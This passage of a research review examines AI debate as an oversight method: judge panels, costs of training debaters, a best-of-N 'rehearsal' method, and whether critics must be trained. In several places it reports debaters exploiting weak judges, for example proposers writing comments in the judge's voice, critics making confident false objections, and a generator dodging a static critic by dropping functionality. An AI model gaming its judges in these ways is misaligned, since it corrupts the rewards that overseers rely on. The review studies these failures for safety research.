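| Seven judges from varied models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

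The debate produced most of the improvements of almost 20 points for people who voted. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so a majority vote added only a point or two. Weighting the votes by confidence added about 4 points. The percentages suggest that there were 72 groups, which would mean that confidence weighting gave the right answer in two more groups than majority voting.

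Discussion didn't help human judges, and it helped model judges only when the panel mixed different models. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority tended to give way, whether or not they were right. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges who started with the right answer gave it up, while only 17.7% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Requiring the panel to agree made this worse, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion.

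Varied panels did better, but Carro and colleagues had also given the panel members different personal backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the mix of models was responsible. They did not test voting with varied panels, though it would be the simplest protection against a trick that works on only one kind of judge. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results. A developer who wants to use several judges should therefore probably choose different models rather than add more copies of the same one.

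### Whether people would fall for the same tricks

People became more accurate after reading these debates, but the debaters had no training in debate, so the results are weak evidence of how people would cope with an opponent trained over thousands of debates to find their weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe their findings as evidence about average debates rather than the worst ones a debater could produce.

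Some of the tricks would probably fail with human judges. Someone reading a solution is unlikely to mistake the opinion of the proposer's imaginary judge for their own. Other tricks might work better on people, who get tired and may not check a quotation or work through a long objection. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words partly to hold their judges' attention, so human judges may need word limits even if exploitation isn't a concern.

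In ordinary debates, counting only confident verdicts can remove some of the errors. When Carro and colleagues counted only the verdicts of people who were at least 85% confident, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. A trained debater, however, could learn to make people confident in wrong answers. Even the untrained consultants in this study made their judges more confident without making them more accurate.

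People are also too slow and expensive to judge every debate in a long training run. A developer would more likely train a model to imitate human judges, as Arnesen and colleagues did, and then train debaters against that model. The debaters would learn the model's weaknesses, which would matter to people only where they share them. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues on models without an opponent, people shared enough of these weaknesses to accept more wrong answers after training, although the reading part of that study had serious flaws. Researchers could test debate the same way, by showing people debates from early and late in a training run, without saying which were which, and comparing how often people reached the right verdict.

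## What training costs, and whether the opponent must be trained

Researchers have to retrain the debaters each time they test whether a penalty, a panel of judges or a different word limit prevents judge exploitation, so the price of a training run limits how many such ideas they can try. Runs would be cheaper and simpler if only the proposer had to be trained, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether an untrained critic is good enough.

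### The price of a small run

The smaller maths project includes an estimate of the computation needed for its longer debates. In each one, the model writes six pieces of text: private reasoning and a solution as the proposer, private reasoning and a critique as the critic, then a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic. Each piece can have up to 768 tokens, so a debate can run to about 4,500. Before writing each piece, the model reads about 200 tokens of instructions and, on average, two earlier pieces, which adds up to about 10,000 tokens per debate. The training algorithm then processes about 8,000 tokens to calculate how to change the weights.

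Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. The prices are what the team paid for its 30-billion-parameter model.

| | Tokens per debate | Tokens per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10,000 | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 4,500 | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Updating the weights | 8,000 | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The total is $2.64 per step, which the team rounds to about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps costs about $250. The estimate leaves out the judge, but a small model that reads each debate once and gives a short verdict adds little.

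Repeating training runs soon gets expensive. Testing four set-ups three times each takes 12 runs and costs $3,000, which the team warns is easy to spend overnight. The same 12 runs could cost ten times as much, $30,000, with a larger or newer model. The team's first estimates were about ten times too low because it had forgotten that each question needs several debates.

By the same calculation, training a proposer alone would cost about 60 cents a step, since the model would write only its reasoning and a solution. Debate in this format costs about four times as much per step.

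The limit of 768 tokens keeps all these figures low. If both debaters could reason privately for 10,000 tokens, the model would generate about 23,000 tokens per debate, five times as many. DeepMind's debaters had no limit on their private reasoning, so $250 is a poor estimate of what a run like theirs would cost.

### What else debate adds to the cost

Kenton and colleagues give no prices, but they explain why debate costs more than training with a judge alone. The proposer needs more steps because the learning rate is quartered and half of each batch goes to the critic. If progress were proportional to both the learning rate and the proposer's share of the batch, the proposer would need eight times as many steps. The paper doesn't give the actual ratio.

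Giving each role its own weights, to keep the two from interfering with each other, would double the memory needed. Kenton and colleagues also mention that debate makes the training software more complex and reinforcement learning harder in general. This creates extra work for engineers, which a price per token doesn't include.

The critic adds nothing to the cost of using the finished model, because DeepMind plans to keep only the proposer's first answer. A developer whose model will answer billions of questions may therefore accept a much more expensive training run for a gain of 2 percentage points. Researchers who want to compare 20 versions of the rules can't spread the cost of training over billions of answers.

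### Rehearsing a debate without training

In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, published a way to imitate some of the effects of training without changing any weights. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge reads each complete debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the judge's probability of "yes", normalized over those two answers.

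The researchers then apply best-of-N selection to both players. When selecting the proposer's solution, they take into account how the critic would respond to each candidate. In earlier tests with debaters, one player's speeches were selected against a placeholder or by asking a model which speech was most persuasive.

With a finite pool, there is no need to draw the n options at random, because a formula gives the probability that best-of-n selection keeps each one. If the pool has N options and r is an option's rank, from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, best-of-n keeps that option with probability

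P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. The difference is the probability that r is the highest rank drawn. The formula allows repeated draws of the same option. The critic's ranking is reversed, so the critique that leaves the solution with the lowest score gets rank N.

The calculation starts at the end of the debate. In the version without rebuttals, it goes like this:

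1. For each solution, the formula gives the probability of each critique under best-of-m selection by the critic.
2. The solution's value is its average score, weighted by those probabilities.
3. The formula ranks the solutions by value and gives the probability of each one under best-of-n selection by the proposer.
4. Proposer accuracy is the total probability of the correct solutions.

Because m and n enter only at this stage, the researchers can put more pressure on one player without generating any new text. In a training run, each such change would take more compute.

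### A small worked tree

In this invented example, the model writes three solutions and three critiques of each, and both players use best-of-2. The formula gives the lowest, middle and highest-ranked options probabilities of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

| Solution | Score without a critique | Scores after each critique | Average score | Value with best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
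| B, wrong | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C, correct | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Solution B looks best to the judge, and only one of its three critiques exposes the error. That critique has the most weight in the last column, where B's value is 5/9 × 0.10 + 3/9 × 0.80 + 1/9 × 0.90 ≈ 0.42.

Choosing a solution at random would be correct 67% of the time. If the proposer uses best-of-2 on the judge's scores without critiques, it exploits the judge's error: B, which is incorrect, ranks highest, and accuracy falls to 44%. With an unoptimised critic, B's average score ranks second and accuracy returns to 67%. With a best-of-2 critic, B ranks last and accuracy rises to 89%.

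The unoptimised critic does fairly well here partly because each solution's value is an average over all its critiques. If the judge saw only one random critique of each solution, B would still rank highest two times out of three, and accuracy would be 59%. So extra critiques can help both by making the average more reliable and by giving the critic more to choose from.

### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

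Arcadia Alignment tested the method on 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, so that selection could improve the results.

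Selecting solutions by the weak judge's score alone made the proposer less accurate on the programming problems, even though it won more often. On the grid puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding an unoptimised critic generally improved the judge's selections. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer also won more often. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers gave lone proposers extra tokens for thinking. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but on Lean proofs the extra thinking helped more.

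Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to proposer accuracy. These results are averages over three judges, and the pattern was similar on 30 randomly chosen questions. Letting the Qwen judge reason before giving its verdict on code also made little difference, except that selection without a critic became more accurate.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the question. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic did help, because it was more likely to work out a numerical counterexample. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find one, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

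One counterexample shows how little the judge may check. The problem concerns a random walk that starts at the centre of a tree with several equal arms and continues until it has visited every point. The proposer guessed a formula that fitted the single sample answer. For two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6 steps. A weak critique also gave 6 and concluded that the formula happened to fit. A stronger one gave 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's score fell from 0.59 to 0.

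The stronger critique, which Arcadia Alignment presents as a successful counterexample, gives the wrong number. The right answer is 5. The walk reaches one end in one step. From there, each trip back through the centre takes two steps and has an even chance of ending at the other end, so the rest takes four steps on average. The formula is also wrong, so the critic's win was the right verdict here, even though its number was mistaken. But a critic selected for confident counterexamples could use the same kind of mistake against a correct solution.

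### The price of the rehearsal

The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model for each question. Arcadia Alignment estimates that these calls cost about $500 a question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a bulk rate, plus about $3 for the judge. If all 28 questions used the full tree, the debaters' text cost about $14,000, as much as 56 of the smaller project's training runs.

The rehearsal is therefore cheap only compared with training a model as capable as Sonnet 4.6. Researchers could simply train a small open model that gives short speeches. But the rehearsal lets them control the pressure on each player separately.

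Nearly all the cost comes from the rebuttals, which make up 50,000 of the calls. At the same price per call, a tree with only solutions and critiques would cost about $25 a question. Adding a fourth turn with 20 samples would raise the cost to about $10,000. The method is therefore best suited to short debates, although the theory of debate relies on long ones to settle the hardest questions.

### What selection can't show

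Best-of-N selection treats every question separately. It can pick a winning phrase when one turns up, but the model doesn't learn to write that phrase more often on the next question. In training, a phrase that wins on one question becomes more likely on all the others. DeepMind's lone proposer, for instance, came to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic in almost every solution. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that training may favour tricks that work on any question and that its method can't study this.

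Selection also can't produce a critique that isn't among the 50. A critic that failed to find a counterexample in 50 attempts might learn to find one after training on hundreds of similar problems. So the researchers' claim that a protocol must succeed under best-of-N to succeed in training seems too strong, though a failure under best-of-N is still a warning.

Noise makes small benefits from a better critic hard to detect. With a pool of 50 critiques, best-of-10 puts 18% of the weight on the top critique and 65% on the top five, so the results depend heavily on a few critiques. The uncertainty grows as the researchers optimise harder. When debates included a rebuttal, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly on code, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish a benefit. The researchers don't claim to have shown that optimising the critic is useless.

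On some tasks, a better critic could also add little, because selecting the proposer's solution against an unoptimised critic already brought accuracy close to its maximum. Optimising the critic might matter only after the proposer has learned to exploit the unoptimised one, and best-of-20 selection may be too weak to produce that.

The debaters couldn't reason privately either. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could reason before speaking might make better objections.

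A follow-up to the study found a large effect from using extra critiques to get a more reliable average, but little effect from using them to find the critique that hurt the solution most, except on programming problems with rebuttals. An untrained critic in these trees therefore has an advantage that it would lack in most training runs, where the judge sees only one critique of each solution. Training averages out some of the noise over many updates, but the trees probably still make an untrained critic look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

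### How much one untrained critique helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggests that a prompted critic can be enough, at least for labelling solutions. The updated essay on that work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports the judge's macro-F1 for eight combinations of models and tasks. The comparison most relevant to training is between a judge that reads only the solution and one that also reads a single critique.

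| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
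| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

One critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four of the eight rows and changed it by no more than about 2 points in the others. Further speeches added almost nothing. In the gpt-oss maths pairing, a developer could just show the judge the solution, which worked as well as debate. The essay counts this pairing as a success for debate because it compares debate with a consultant that keeps defending its solution, and that defence lowered the judge's score to 0.68.

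Critics helped only where they were better classifiers than the judge and the judge checked their claims. In the correct verdicts on code that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Extra computing alone didn't explain the benefit, since on code, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate.

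Even successful judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this gap exists because critics fail on harder questions. Still, *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that the judge was probably often just adopting the critic's opinion.

That matters for training because these critics could agree with the proposer. When a judge can't solve the problem, a capable critic's agreement is useful information. A critic rewarded for defeating the proposer learns to object to everything, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to rely on the content of the objections, which is harder. In a comment on the essay, Julian Michael objected that the helpful kind of critic was part of "a scaffolded grader" rather than an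 adversarial debater.

Michael's objection is fair if the aim is to test the game that Irving and colleagues proposed. A developer who only wants a more reliable reward may not care what the set-up is called. But the experiments measure the reward before any model is trained on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explicitly leaves open whether the rebuttals would help in training and whether better labels would lead to better models. Its researchers plan to train debaters both in a zero-sum game and in one that gives neither player a reward when they agree and penalises both if the agreed solution is wrong.

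### Static critics in training

A static critic, whose weights stay fixed while the proposer trains, would make a run cheaper. In the smaller project's estimate, more than half of the tokens used to update the weights come from the critic, and leaving them out would save about 77 cents a step, more than a quarter of the total cost. The developer also wouldn't have to keep two changing players in balance, and could perhaps use a higher learning rate.

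Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, using existing models as frozen critics, and got results similar to or worse than training without a critic. They concluded that training the critic with the proposer is essential. They report the result in a single sentence, without figures, which is weak support for that conclusion.

One possible cause of this result is that the frozen critics were less capable than the model they criticised. Another is that they agreed too readily. Under DeepMind's standard prompt, the critic often conceded until training taught it not to, and a frozen critic with the same prompt would have kept conceding. Arcadia Alignment avoided this problem by forbidding its critics to concede. Kenton and colleagues don't say which prompt their frozen critics received, so the second explanation is a guess.

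Another, more general reason to expect static critics to fail in a long training run is that a fixed critic and a fixed judge act as one fixed judge with an extra stage of reasoning. The proposer is then back in the single-player baseline, although with a better judge, and Kenton and colleagues' suspicion of any fixed source of reward applies here too. The proposer could learn which errors the critic tends to miss, or how to word a solution so that the critic's objections sound weak. A critic that is also training can respond, at least until it reaches the limit of its ability or starts to exploit the judge instead.

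*RLAC* (2025) offers some evidence of this from a related kind of training. A generator wrote code, and a critic proposed tests to expose its bugs. An external validator checked the critic's claims, so neither player had to persuade a weak judge. With a static critic, the generator levelled off at solving 92.1% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.3% when the critic trained too. The static critic kept proposing slight variations of earlier tests, and the generator learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs or leaving things out instead of fixing the bugs.

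The difference of 1.2 points is small, but the generator behaved as one would expect if a static critic becomes predictable. Training the critic was also safer there than in debate, because the validator could reject false claims and the critic therefore had less to gain from inventing faults. In a debate before a weak judge, training may improve the critic's valid objections but also make its false ones more convincing.

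These results may differ because a trained critic becomes more valuable the longer the proposer trains. At the start, a trained critic and a static one are the same model. The prompted experiments test that starting point, and Arcadia Alignment's selection goes only slightly beyond it, which may be why both found an untrained critic good enough. DeepMind trained for much longer, which gave the proposer more time to learn a static critic's weaknesses.

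This account resolves only part of the conflict. If a static critic helps at first, a run with one should reach a higher peak than a run with none, even if its accuracy later falls. DeepMind's frozen critics apparently brought no improvement at all. Either those particular critics were unhelpful from the start, or the benefit that Arcadia Alignment measured doesn't carry over from selection to training.

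### An experiment that could settle it

Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its rehearsal with full training runs. A clear test would train the same proposer, with the same questions and judge, under four conditions: no critic, a static critic, a critic that trains throughout, and a critic that trains first and is then frozen. The last condition would test whether a skilled critic must also keep adapting. If the frozen critic did as well as the one that kept training, a developer could train one good critic and reuse it. If it helped at first and then stopped working, the critic would need to keep training as the proposer changed.

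The critics should all have the same instructions and word limit, or a difference in their prompts could decide the result. They should also have separate weights from the proposer. If they shared weights, practice as a critic might make the proposer better at finding its own mistakes, and a trained critic would seem more valuable as an opponent than it is. The proposer should get the same number of attempts and the same learning rate in every run, and a separate comparison should give each run the same total compute.

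The runs would have to continue well past the point where the lone proposer's accuracy starts to fall. If the critic has to adapt, the run with the static critic should match the run whose critic is still training for a while, and then its reward should rise while its accuracy falls. If accuracy holds up equally well in both runs, training the critic would be hard to justify on those tasks.

Four runs of each kind would be a reasonable start. If accuracy varied by about 1 percentage point between identical runs, the difference between two groups of four would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is small enough to detect a difference somewhat larger than the 2 points that separated debate from the baseline at DeepMind. At the smaller project's prices, the 16 runs would cost at most $4,000, about as much as eight questions in the full rehearsal. But that project's problems were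 too easy for its model, and short runs might end before a static critic fails. Harder problems, longer reasoning and more steps could easily make the price ten times higher.
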